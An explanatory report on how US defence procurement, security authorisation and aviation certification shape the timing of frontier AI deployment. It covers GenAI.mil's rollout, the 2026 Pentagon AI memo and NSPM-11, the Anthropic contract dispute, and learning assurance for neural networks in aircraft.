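# Procurement and Certification Cycles as a Brake on the Deployment of Frontier AI

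## What are procurement and certification cycles, and how is a delay measured?

Procurement and certification cycles are the procedures an institution must complete before it may use a new system: buying it, accepting the security risk of running it and, for products such as aircraft parts and medical devices, waiting for a regulator to find it safe. Their length varies widely. A major US weapon programme takes just over 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, according to *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), a yearly report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. Google's large language model Gemini 3.1 Pro reached US Department of Defense staff eight weeks after commercial customers, according to a Google executive in Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026).

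These two figures are measured from different starting points. GAO counts from the start of a programme, so its 12 years include designing and building a new weapon. The eight weeks begin with a finished product already on sale. Comparisons between slow and fast institutions often mix starting points in this way, so the terms need careful definition.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given date, and it can lose that label within months when a better one appears. A general-purpose model can do many tasks without being built for any one of them. The legal definition in the European Union's AI Act, quoted by the European Commission, requires the model to be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", however its maker brings it to market. Today's frontier language models are general-purpose, but many general-purpose models are far from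 the frontier. A language model from two years ago, for example, can still draft letters and summarise reports.

### Who approves, and on what evidence

Approval here means any purchase decision, security authorisation or safety certification that an institution must complete before using a system. A product may need all three, and different people decide each one.

Procurement is the process of buying goods and services. Under US federal rules, it begins when an agency establishes what it needs, well before anyone signs a contract, and it covers leased services, ready-made products and products a supplier still has to develop. For the most expensive weapons, an official called the milestone decision authority approves the acquisition strategy at each major decision point. The evidence for these decisions includes a baseline for cost, schedule and performance, set early in the programme,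 and later test results and reviews of whether the design is ready for production. Buying a chatbot subscription involves far less, but the terms of the contract can still stop it. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a plan to add Anthropic's model Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's department-wide AI platform, collapsed after the company sought contractual limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on any lawful use.

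Security authorisation concerns whether an information system is safe enough to run on the institution's networks. In the US government, this decision is called an authorization to operate (ATO). *Approval to Operate*, a glossary entry from the federal standards agency NIST, says that a senior official makes the decision and explicitly accepts the risk, based on an agreed set of security and privacy controls. Controls are safeguards such as access restrictions, encryption and activity logs. NIST also requires a valid ATO before any system starts or continues to operate, and a senior privacy official must review the file if the system handles personal information. The Pentagon also grades cloud services by "Impact Level". Vincent reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model both cleared Impact Level 5, the top grade for sensitive unclassified data, before they joined GenAI.mil on 31 August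 2026.

An ATO is therefore mainly evidence about the risk of leaks and intrusions, and its definition does not cover whether a language model's answers are correct. The official who accepts the risk, including risk to outsiders, works for the agency that wants the tool. This presumably makes it easier to hurry the authorization when the agency's leadership wants a tool quickly.

Certification requires a regulator to find that a product meets set safety requirements. Users such as airlines and hospitals cannot waive those requirements by accepting the risk themselves. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft and their parts, and the Food and Drug Administration decides which medical devices may go on sale. The manufacturer supplies the evidence, which includes analyses, test results and sometimes clinical data. In 510(k) clearance, a common route for medical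 devices, the manufacturer uses much of the evidence to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

### Four steps from invention to spread

Approval is one step in a longer sequence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe that sequence for AI by adapting the older theory of how innovations diffuse. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises the steps as inventions, products that use them, adoption of the products, and changes to organisations, laws and norms that support wide use. Later steps depend on earlier ones. In an example from a review of their work in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, a laboratory creates a new language model, a company builds a better legal research tool on it, and law firms then have to be persuaded to adopt the tool in large numbers.

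Narayanan and Kapoor's third stage is early use by individuals. In the institutions considered here, a formal decision comes before such use, because a soldier or a nurse may not use a tool at work until someone has approved it. The four steps are then the invention of a method, a product built on it, an institution's decision to adopt the product, and the product's spread through daily work. For GenAI.mil, the invention was the large language model and the product was Gemini for Government. The decision by the War Department, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, took effect when the platform opened on 9 December 2025. The department announced that AI had "reached all desktops in the Pentagon" and in American bases worldwide. Staff's later use of the platform belongs to the fourth step.

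Each step needs its own kind of measurement. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan pairs methods with benchmarks, products with "uplift studies" (experiments on how much better people work with the tool), early adoption with surveys, and the last stage with economic indicators. So a good benchmark score is weak evidence about anything later in the chain. His example is the bar exam, which AI can pass, but a lawyer's job is not to answer exam questions.

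### Measuring the delay

The adoption lag is the time between a technology's availability and its use by an institution. It has two parts:

adoption lag = access lag + time from access to reliance

The access lag runs from a model's public release to the day an institution's staff may use it. The rest of the delay is the time staff take to learn the tool, fit it into their routines and come to rely on it. Procurement, authorisation and certification mainly affect the access lag. Most of the later delay comes from training, habit and reorganisation, which faster approval does little to shorten.

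Even the access lag depends on which dates are used. Some Pentagon staff had used Gemini 3.1 Pro in preview for several weeks before its general launch on the platform, so their lag was shorter than eight weeks. ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil three years and nine months after its public release in November 2022, nearly nine months after officials said in December 2025 that it would soon follow Gemini, and 29 weeks after OpenAI announced the arrangement on 9 February 2026 in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports months of security testing before the launch. All three counts are correct, but only the first starts from a public release, and ChatGPT ran on a much weaker model in 2022 than in 2026. A strict measurement would follow one named model from its release to its arrival. Claude still had no arrival date on GenAI.mil at the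 end of August, so any average over approved models leaves out the longest waits.

Published figures are weakest for the second part of the lag. In April 2026 about 1.3 million people were actively using GenAI.mil, out of up to 3 million with access. Fortune (2026) reported 1.7 million users by the end of August, or about 57% of the workforce. Uptake was quick, but the number of users is a poor measure of reliance. Narayanan's slides report that 40% of US adults use generative AI, but that it is used in only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. Those last figures date from 2025 and usage has surely risen since, but the distinction between use and reliance still matters. *Artificial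 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats it as central to the disagreement between people who expect AI to transform the economy quickly and people who expect that to take decades, with the first group pointing to sign-ups and the second to deep integration into work.

Published estimates often merge the two parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that healthcare AI often needs another three to five years after it matches human diagnosis in research settings. That span covers regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training, so it does not show the regulator's share. Coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release. The two ranges overlap, which suggests that much of the delay does not come from regulators.

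Time is also an incomplete measure of how far behind an institution is. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the best public model and the one an institution's staff may use. An eight-week delay can leave almost no gap in a quiet period and a large one just after a major release. A gap can exist even when the access lag is zero, if the institution buys from one company and a competitor has the better model.

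### Why general-purpose models fit badly

Approval procedures are designed for a fixed product with a stated purpose. GAO describes the traditional, linear way of developing a weapon as one in which the programme defines its requirements fully at the start and officials measure performance against a baseline from early in development. GAO has long criticised this approach because the finished system may be obsolete on delivery, and in June 2026 testimony it contrasted the 12-year average with commercial technology cycles "measured in months". However, a fixed product has an advantage for safety evidence, because the people who test a braking system, for example, know what it is for and test the same system that customers will get.

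A language model has no such stated purpose. One member of Navy Recruiting Command used Gemini to build a personnel database, while a laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency used generative AI to draft statements of work. By April 2026 Pentagon users had also built more than 100,000 AI agents on GenAI.mil, programs in which a model carries out tasks without a person directing each step. Nextgov reports that these agents are authorised at Impact Level 5. No official could have examined 100,000 uses in advance, and the department did not try to. Its chief data officer, Gavin Kliger, said that it supplies the tools without prescribing how people use them.

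The product also changes over time. GenAI.mil opened in December, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, and the platform offered it in April. Google designed the service so that the department can add new models as they appear, according to eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google’s Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers*. If a hospital's model had to pass a three-year review, the maker could keep the same model and fall further behind newer ones, or switch to a newer model that the test results would not cover.

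Institutions can avoid this problem by approving something narrower or broader than the model. They can approve one application for one purpose, such as flagging fractures on X-rays, and forbid all other uses. Or they can approve the environment in which the model runs and allow the models inside it to change, as the Pentagon has done. Approving the environment is fast because it establishes that sensitive data stays where it should, but very little about how a new model behaves when 1.7 million people use it for any purpose they choose.

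### Reducing, postponing and relocating a risk

Two claims about these delays recur in debates about AI safety. The first is that delay reduces risk. It draws on Narayanan and Kapoor's view that harm arises when people deploy AI, so each approval required before deployment is a chance to prevent it. The second is that delay shifts risk to people and places that no approval covers. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, makes a version of this case for national security, arguing that the United States and its allies must not slow their defences while adversaries speed up their attacks.

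The claims are easier to test with three outcomes kept apart.

- **Reducing** a risk makes the total expected harm smaller: a security review finds that a chatbot exposes patient records, and the vendor repairs it before any hospital connects.
- **Postponing** a risk leaves the harm the same size but later: a hospital waits two years and then installs a model that invents drug doses as often as it would have on the first day.
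- **Relocating** a risk moves the harm to other people or places: a ministry bans a chatbot, and its staff paste the same confidential documents into personal accounts at home.

Postponing harm can reduce it, but only if somebody uses the time well. Other users may discover the faults first, the developer may fix them, or the institution may train its staff. Relocating harm can make the total larger or smaller, depending on how careful the new users are. It can also move risk back to the developer, whose staff may use a model long before any customer applies for approval. *General-purpose AI models*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the AI Act's full definition, which does not cover that case because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

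While it waits for approval, an institution cannot tell from its own records whether the delay has reduced the danger, postponed it, or moved it elsewhere. A hospital without an approved chatbot has no chatbot incidents to report in any of these cases, even if its doctors are using chatbots on their own phones. Distinguishing the cases requires evidence from before and after approval, and from both inside and outside the institution.

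## How long does US defence acquisition take, and why did chatbots arrive sooner than weapons?

The US Department of Defense buys major weapons and chatbots under the same body of law, but a major weapon takes more than a decade to reach its first users, while the chatbots took weeks or months. Much of the difference arises because the department pays for a weapon to be designed, tested and manufactured, whereas a chatbot arrives finished and staff open it in a browser on computers they already have. Since January 2026 officials have also tried to shorten the few steps that remain for commercial AI, with partial success.

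### From requirement to fielding

Programme managers can choose among six acquisition routes, which the department calls pathways, and can combine them. The full-length route, for the most expensive equipment, has roughly six steps:

1. Requirement: a military service identifies something it cannot yet do, such as tracking a new kind of missile, and writes down what a new system must achieve.
2. Budget: the service adds the programme to its multi-year spending plan, the Pentagon carries it into the president's budget, and Congress votes the money. The services write these plans well ahead, so a new need can wait about two years for its first funds.
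3. Contract: companies bid and officials choose a winner. A losing bidder can protest to GAO, which has 100 days to decide. A senior official must also approve the start of formal development, a decision point known as Milestone B.
4. Development: engineers design the system, build prototypes and make the parts work together, while officials compare cost, schedule and performance with the baseline.
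5. Testing: engineers check the prototypes against the specification, and military crews then try them in realistic conditions. Department policy also requires every programme to run repeated cybersecurity tests.
6. Fielding: the factory starts with small batches and moves to full production. The first units receive the equipment, train on it and learn to maintain it. When they can use it on a mission, the programme has reached "initial operational capability".

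Each step depends on the one before. If engineers discover in the sixth year that a radar cannot reach its required range, officials must relax the requirement or pay for a redesign, and either choice can reopen reviews the programme has already passed. GAO counts "overly prescriptive requirements" among the persistent causes of delay. In November 2025 the Pentagon's leadership ordered changes to how the services set requirements.

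For its July 2026 assessment, GAO examined 104 of the costliest programmes: 75 major ones, 23 on a faster route and six still in planning. The department expects to spend more than $2.4 trillion on its most expensive weapons. The average time to deliver a capability rose over the year to more than 12 years, and GAO expects it to rise again. Several programmes have postponed intermediate decisions without moving their final delivery dates, which makes those dates hard to believe. Others have not set a new date.

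The 12-year figure is therefore partly a forecast, and probably an optimistic one. Some of the data behind it are also old, because the department issued no comprehensive set of programme reports for fiscal year 2024 and GAO had to take some costs and schedules from December 2023 reports. The average covers only the most expensive purchases, so it is a poor guide to how long the department takes to buy a truck or a software licence.

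GAO thinks the way weapons are developed explains much of the delay. It studied 14 leading companies and found that they first field a "minimum viable product", a version with just enough capability to be useful, and then improve it in repeated cycles. Few weapon programmes do this. GAO has recommended changes along these lines since 2022, and the department has agreed with many of them but has not fully carried them out.

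### The route that should take five years

The department already has a faster route for weapons, called the middle tier of acquisition. Programmes on it are supposed to finish a prototype, or field a system that needs little further development, within five years. The 23 large programmes now on it will cost at least $49 billion. That total has grown, mainly because more of the biggest and slowest programmes have moved onto it.

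According to GAO, 40 programmes joined the route between 2018 and 2025, and 18 of those started with immature technology, meaning components that nobody had yet shown to work in anything like their intended setting. Nine programmes started with several immature technologies and have made limited progress on them. Programmes are also reaching the end of the route without a system that troops can use. The five-year limit applies only to time on the route, so a programme can leave on schedule and continue development on another pathway.

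GAO recommended that programmes on fast routes start only with mature technology, or develop the immature parts separately, and the department agreed. Its Acquisition Transformation Strategy of November 2025 has similar aims, and suggests a new pathway that could deliver a "kill chain" (the linked sensors, communications and weapons that find and strike a target) within 24 months, using products already on the market. Congress also wrote a stronger preference for commercial products into the defence authorisation act for 2026. These plans may be hard to carry out, since GAO found in both 2024 and 2025 that the department had struggled to implement earlier reforms with the same aim.

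### How a commercial model reaches staff

A chatbot needs a contract, a cloud service that can hold military data, and an authorization to operate. The department had much of this in place before GenAI.mil opened. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion since December 2022, so officials can order computing without starting a new competition each time. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the department's lead office for AI, was already running a pilot with OpenAI before it put ChatGPT on the platform. OpenAI described the addition, announced in February 2026, as an extension of that pilot.

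The security work a service needs depends largely on the data it handles. The department sorts cloud services into Impact Levels according to the information they may hold. Level 2 covers public information. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, which is material that law or policy restricts, such as personnel files and technical drawings. Level 5 covers the more sensitive part of that category, and Level 6 covers information classified as Secret. Once a cloud provider has earned a level, the many services it can host all reuse the same evidence about data centres, encryption and staff vetting, so the official who signs the ATO for a new service can concentrate on what is new about it.

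How much new work is needed depends on the supplier. Google met the government's requirements through software controls inside its ordinary commercial cloud, rather than building physically separate data centres for government customers. Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public sector business, told Nextgov that this lets the company get its commercial software accredited faster than its competitors. She has a commercial interest in saying so, but the record on GenAI.mil is consistent with her claim. OpenAI had to make a separate version of ChatGPT that could handle controlled unclassified information. Tucker reports that this work began in February 2026 and took until the end of August.

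These steps take less time than building a weapon partly because the product is already finished. Nobody has to manufacture anything or train a maintenance crew either, and a web service reaches a base in Japan on the same day as an office in Virginia. Officials can also withdraw a chatbot in an afternoon, so a mistaken approval is easier to correct than a faulty missile. In GAO's terms, a commercial chatbot is a fast programme that starts with mature technology.

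The comparison leaves out the years of work behind the chatbot, though. Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in June 2017, eight and a half years before GenAI.mil opened. The chatbot's schedule is much closer to the weapon's if it is counted from the transformer's invention. Private companies did most of that development with their own money and without needing the department's approval, so procurement could only have slowed the last part.

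The department also asked for less evidence that chatbots worked. Military crews spend months testing whether a new radar works, but an ATO includes no such trial. Earlier commercial use is weak evidence that a chatbot will, for example, summarise a contract correctly. Millions of people had used these models before the Pentagon did, but mostly for other tasks, where wrong answers had less serious consequences.

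### The January 2026 memo

In a six-page strategy memo dated 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the CDAO to work with suppliers so that the latest models are in use within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). He argued that the department could not work with models that were months or years old. The ability to meet this deadline became "a primary procurement criterion" for future model purchases.

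He also wanted to remove the "blockers" listed in the memo, which include ATOs, testing and evaluation, certification, contracting and restrictions on sharing data. Under the memo, the under secretary for research and engineering sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not in statute. This power is wide because the department wrote many of its own rules on testing and security. An office that refuses a CDAO request for data must justify the refusal within seven days.

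Congress can still add steps that the board cannot waive. The 2026 defence authorisation act requires the department to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, with guidelines for buying future ones, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The framework could fill a gap that the ATO leaves by examining how models behave as well as how securely they run. It would also take time, making a 30-day target harder to meet.

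Hegseth wrote in the memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means that a system pursues the goals its designers and users intend. Hegseth did not define the word and may have meant something looser, such as agreement between offices, but the AI meaning seems more likely in a memo about deploying models. On that reading, he was telling commanders to field systems that may not always do what their users want, because a rival fielding them sooner is the greater danger.

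This position is defensible for some uses. If a chatbot drafts a poor travel request, someone corrects it and the staff learn something about the tool. But the sentence doesn't limit the uses it covers. The memo's seven priority projects include GenAI.mil and Agent Network, which concerns AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The risks of imperfect alignment are very different in the two, and Hegseth gave no estimate for either.

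### NSPM-11 and the directive on autonomous weapons

President Trump gave the policy more weight on 5 June 2026, when he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security and extended the push for speed to the intelligence agencies. Agencies must make the most advanced frontier models available to national security staff "without delay". They must also test their AI systems for security and function, and ensure they are reliable and controllable. The memorandum has no rule for cases where testing causes delay.

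Trump set deadlines of 3 September (90 days) and 3 October (120 days). By the first, the Secretary of War had to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and other officials had to produce a governance policy for AI in national security systems, a classified annex and a plan for access to computing power. The tasks due by the second included new procurement processes to close the "capability gap" between the public and national security staff, a joint strategy for managing AI risk, and standard methods for testing AI.

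The directive is the easiest of these tasks to check, and the department appears to have missed its deadline. No revised version seems to have become public by early December, three months after the due date. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether agencies met the other deadlines, because the annex is classified, the procurement reviews are internal, and the testing methods go to White House officials for review before any publication.

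A late revision of Directive 3000.09 matters because the directive contains one of the few military approvals that examine how an autonomous system behaves. The Department of Defense first issued it in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is meant to make failures that lead to unintended attacks less likely and less harmful. Officials review a covered weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding, according to a Pentagon official whom Breaking Defense interviewed when the 2023 version came out. The deputy secretary may waive either review "in cases of urgent military need".

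Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. He worried that quickly rewriting the autonomous weapons policy would shorten testing, speed up fielding or reduce commanders' ability to exercise human judgement over the use of force, and he asked what the department would do to limit those risks. In the letter, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he wrote that the existing procedures are there to ensure that autonomous weapons work as intended, operate within geographic limits and allow people to stop them.

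DefenseScoop adds that the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the reviews. That makes it hard to test either the critics' case that the reviews stop dangerous weapons or the administration's case that they delay useful ones. The department must now reconsider the directive every year, whereas the 2012 version lasted a little over ten years.

The directive covers autonomous functions in weapon systems, so a chatbot that drafts a logistics plan falls outside it. Software that summarises intelligence for an officer choosing targets may also fall outside it, as long as a person makes the decision and the software controls no weapon. A general-purpose model can therefore inform decisions about the use of force after an ordinary software approval.

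### Testing the 30-day target

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the clearest dated case on GenAI.mil. It took eight weeks to reach general launch there, nearly twice Hegseth's 30-day target. If the preview counts, the first users may have waited close to 30 days, but the target is for models that are "deployed", and most of the department had to wait for the general launch.

ChatGPT took much longer. The Department of War announced the partnership on 9 February in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. In mid-June an OpenAI official expected a launch in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It went live on 31 August, about eight weeks later than expected and 203 days after the announcement. That day a department official told Vincent that the department was moving "at wartime speed". Grok arrived at the same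 time, almost nine months after officials had first said that it would soon join the platform.

The 203 days measure how long the department takes to bring in a new supplier, not how quickly it updates a model. A fairer test of the target will be how soon each later OpenAI model replaces the one now in ChatGPT Mil, the military version of ChatGPT.

In these two cases, the department took eight weeks to add a new model from a supplier it had already approved, but more than half a year to approve a new supplier's service for the same kind of data. To reach 30 days reliably, officials would have to treat a new model as a routine update to an authorised service. Each update would then give more than a million people a new model that the department had had little time to study. The department would depend on the developer's own safety testing, as commercial customers usually do already.

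Pentagon users who get access to a model may also not get all of its features. ChatGPT Mil opened with chat, files, projects and custom versions for repeated tasks, and the department said other features would follow. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports a US official's complaint in September that GenAI.mil had no API access, which lets other programs call a model, and could not work inside an email inbox. The official also said, "I can't build agents". This seems to conflict with the 100,000 agents that Pentagon users had built by April, unless the official meant agents that act across other software. A model can meet the 30-day target and still be much less useful inside the Pentagon than outside it.

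### How many people use it

The number of GenAI.mil users grew quickly at first and then more slowly. Hale (2026) reports the number for June in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*. By the start of July it was almost 1.7 million, according to Kelley (2026) in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. Two months later, when ChatGPT had arrived, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported about the same number in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*.

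| Date | Users of GenAI.mil | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-December 2025, one week after launch | 500,000 | Nextgov, quoting Google |
| January 2026, one month after launch | 1 million | Nextgov, quoting Google |
| 9 February 2026 | more than 1 million | Department of War |
| April 2026 | more than 1.3 million | Nextgov, quoting the Pentagon |
| 20 June 2026 | 1.5 million | Hale |
| 2 July 2026 | almost 1.7 million | Kelley |
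| End of August 2026 | 1.7 million | Quiroz-Gutierrez |

The figures are not strictly comparable. The February figure covers "unique users", including anyone who has tried the platform once, while the April figure covers only people actively using it. The flat stretch in July and August may mean most of the willing staff had already joined, or only that officials were repeating an old number. Either way, the platform gained more than half its eventual users in its first month, when Gemini was the only model on it.

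Pentagon officials disagree about how voluntary this growth was. Gavin Kliger, the chief data officer, called it organic. But Hegseth had made adoption rates a department metric, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has publicly urged staff to use the platform. In September, one official told Vincent about an "edict" that nobody on a team may bring in work that has not been through AI at least once. Under such a rule, user numbers are weak evidence of whether staff find the tool useful.

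### Classified networks and the Anthropic dispute

Frontier models also run on the Pentagon's classified networks, where the department has added suppliers and removed one. Until 2026 it depended on Anthropic alone for this work. Anthropic's Claude models were in use across military systems and in other contractors' products, including Palantir's Maven, which combines intelligence and battlefield data for commanders. Michael said in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whichever company made it, because the lead in AI changes every month.

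Anthropic and the department disagreed over contract terms. Hegseth's January memo had told procurement officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. Anthropic wanted to keep its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. After negotiations broke down, the department formally designated the company a "supply-chain risk" around the end of February. It also ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all national security systems, and Anthropic sued.

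The removal went ahead during the lawsuit. Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by 10 September and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. Maven had finished moving months earlier. He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both, though he had an obvious interest in saying so and gave no measurements. He also didn't say when each model arrived, so it is unclear whether the department met its 30-day target for classified work.

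Classified systems need not be the slowest to get new models. Maven had moved to its new models months before ChatGPT and Grok opened to office staff on GenAI.mil. One likely reason is that Maven was already authorised and its contractor could change the model inside it. Another is that the order to remove Claude set a deadline, while the launch of a second and third office chatbot had none.

In late August a federal district judge in California ruled that the designation and the department's actions against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless", Vincent reported. The ruling did not restore the department's use of Claude, because the department had designated the company under two laws, and the challenge under the second goes directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. That court had not suspended the designation, so Michael regarded it as still in force. The case was pending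 in mid-September, and he expected a decision within a month or two.

No one in the dispute argued that Claude had failed a security review or a safety test. The department had approved it for its most sensitive networks and relied on it there. A purchase decision removed it, and the disputed clauses were themselves safety measures, restricting two uses that the company considered too dangerous. The department argues that elected officials and the courts decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, and that a supplier should not have a veto over a tool that troops depend on in a war. That is a serious argument about who should set the limits, but procurement in this case still filtered out a restriction on how the military may use AI.

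NSPM-11 made this position policy for all national security agencies. They must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops rely on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The White House named no company, but the description fits its view of Anthropic. A developer that insists on its own limits on military use can now lose the contract before any security official reviews its model.

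## Why has so little machine learning been certified for aircraft?

Airlines cannot accept the risk themselves, so a regulator must approve machine learning before it can help fly a plane. By early December 2026, neither the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) nor the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) appeared to have certified a neural network for a safety-critical job on a civil aircraft, although one company had applied for that approval in December 2021.

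Much of the delay has a technical cause. To certify aviation software, engineers must explain why each part of a program is there, and nobody can do that for the millions of numbers inside a trained neural network. Regulators and manufacturers began work on an alternative standard in 2019 and are still writing it.

### Assurance levels and traceable code

For each function on an aircraft, engineers work out how it could fail and how bad the result would be, then assign the function a design assurance level from A to E. The level determines how much evidence the manufacturer must give the regulator. The FAA and EASA accept the same standard for software evidence, DO-178C, which Europe publishes as ED-12C.

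| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | Lining the aircraft up with the runway automatically |
| B | Hazardous | Landing automatically in an emergency |
| C | Major | Spotting other aircraft by camera |
| D | Minor | Recommending a cruising altitude |
| E | No safety effect | Passenger entertainment |

The first four examples are machine learning functions that companies or researchers have proposed. The scale is more lenient for small drones. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, its July 2024 plan for bringing AI into aircraft, suggests that level D may be enough for them even if a failure could cause a loss of control.

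The software standard breaks large requirements into small ones. Engineers write down what the aircraft must do, then what each system must do, then what each piece of software must do, and only then write code. At levels A to C, every line of source code must trace back to a requirement. Tests must run every statement at level C, and at level A they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If an inspector finds code that serves no requirement, the manufacturer must remove or justify it, even if it looks harmless.

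Testing alone cannot show that a failure is extremely rare. Regulators want a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n* per hour. Showing a rate of one in a billion would therefore take three billion hours without a failure, which no manufacturer can fly before certification. Aviation relies on a traceable development process for the assurance that testing cannot provide.

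### How a neural network breaks the chain

A conventional device for warning pilots of nearby aircraft receives the positions that those aircraft broadcast by radio. One of its requirements might be to sound an alert when another aircraft is within two miles. Engineers split that into smaller requirements: read the position, calculate the distance, compare it with two miles, and sound the alert. A programmer writes a few lines of code for each. An inspector can point to the line that makes the comparison, see which requirement it serves, and check the test in which an aircraft moves from 2.1 miles away to 1.9.

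Now suppose the device has to use a camera to spot aircraft that broadcast nothing, such as some gliders. The requirement to detect a Cessna 172, a common four-seat plane, at two miles is easy to write, but nobody knows how to turn it into rules about pixels. Engineers instead show a neural network many labelled images and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers are good enough. The weights replace the code, and no single weight corresponds to a wing, a distance or a requirement. In its roadmap, the FAA says "those links are broken".

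Other parts of the standard also fail for machine learning. Running every line of a conventional program in testing is some evidence that the testing was thorough. But every input to a neural network exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single image can achieve 100% coverage, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace. Safety engineers also normally list the ways each component can fail, but the FAA warns that odd behaviour in a learned component may not be identifiable in advance.

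Machine learning is hard to certify because nobody can say what a trained network will do with an input that no one has tried. People often assume the difficulty is randomness, and the standards body EUROCAE describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" in the remit of its working group WG-114. But developers of airborne systems train the network on the ground and then freeze it, so it gives the same output every time it receives the same input.

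### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's answer is "learning assurance", a planned set of checks on the data and the training. The checks are intended to show that engineers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model will work on inputs it has not seen. EASA developed the idea with Daedalean, a Swiss company founded in 2016 that makes vision systems for aircraft, and they published two joint reports, in 2020 and 2021. Daedalean's first product, PilotEye, is a camera system it is developing with the American avionics maker Avidyne, and it illustrates what each step involves.

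The developer first defines the system's operational domain, the conditions in which it must work. For a camera, these include the light, weather, terrain, altitudes and types of aircraft it will meet. PilotEye tolerates some dirt, fog and rain on the lens but gets worse as visibility falls, according to *Daedalean PilotEye*, an October 2025 article from AOPA, the US association of private pilots. Its operational domain would therefore need to include the lowest visibility at which a pilot should rely on it.

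The developer must also show that its images represent the whole operational domain, that the labels are correct, and that the test images are separate from the training images. Aerospace Testing International reported that by May 2023 Daedalean had recorded about 500 hours of flight video in rented aircraft and taken from it 1.2 million images of 7,000 encounters with other aircraft. People then marked the aircraft in the images. The number of encounters matters more than the number of images, because pictures of the same plane taken seconds apart are nearly identical. If some of those pictures were in the training data and others in the test data, the network's score would overstate its performance.

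Developers train the model offline, in their own laboratories. EASA wants enough documentation to trace each version back to the data and settings that produced it, so that investigators can look for the cause of a later fault.

Then the developer tests the model on data it has not seen, checks that small disturbances in the image do not change the answer, and tries to measure how well the model generalises. The same 3/*n* rule applies, so if PilotEye missed nothing in 7,000 separate test encounters, the developer could claim a miss rate below about one in 2,300. Aerospace Testing International gives the general target as more than 99% correct, with the exact figure depending on the function. That record would therefore be enough for some uses, but far too little for a level A function.

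Flight trials have been smaller. In 2022 the FAA published a study of Daedalean's landing guidance that included 18 landings on two flights in Florida. According to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*, the system recognised both runways from its training data and runways it had not been trained on. This is encouraging evidence that the system generalises, but even 18 perfect landings would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 15%.

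Finally, engineers move the model from the laboratory's powerful computers to the small one on the aircraft and show that its behaviour has not degraded. From there the usual software rules apply again. Engineers draw the traditional process as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. The model stays frozen in service. Any newly trained version needs its own assurance before it can fly, which slows security fixes as well as improvements.

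Learning assurance replaces an explanation of each part with evidence about how engineers made the whole and how well it performed, but it does not restore the missing links. EASA accepts this evidence only where the stakes are moderate. At first, it will accept no machine learning at level A or B, and only models trained offline on labelled examples. The FAA thinks the draft industry standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. It wants applicants to measure properties of that model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input.

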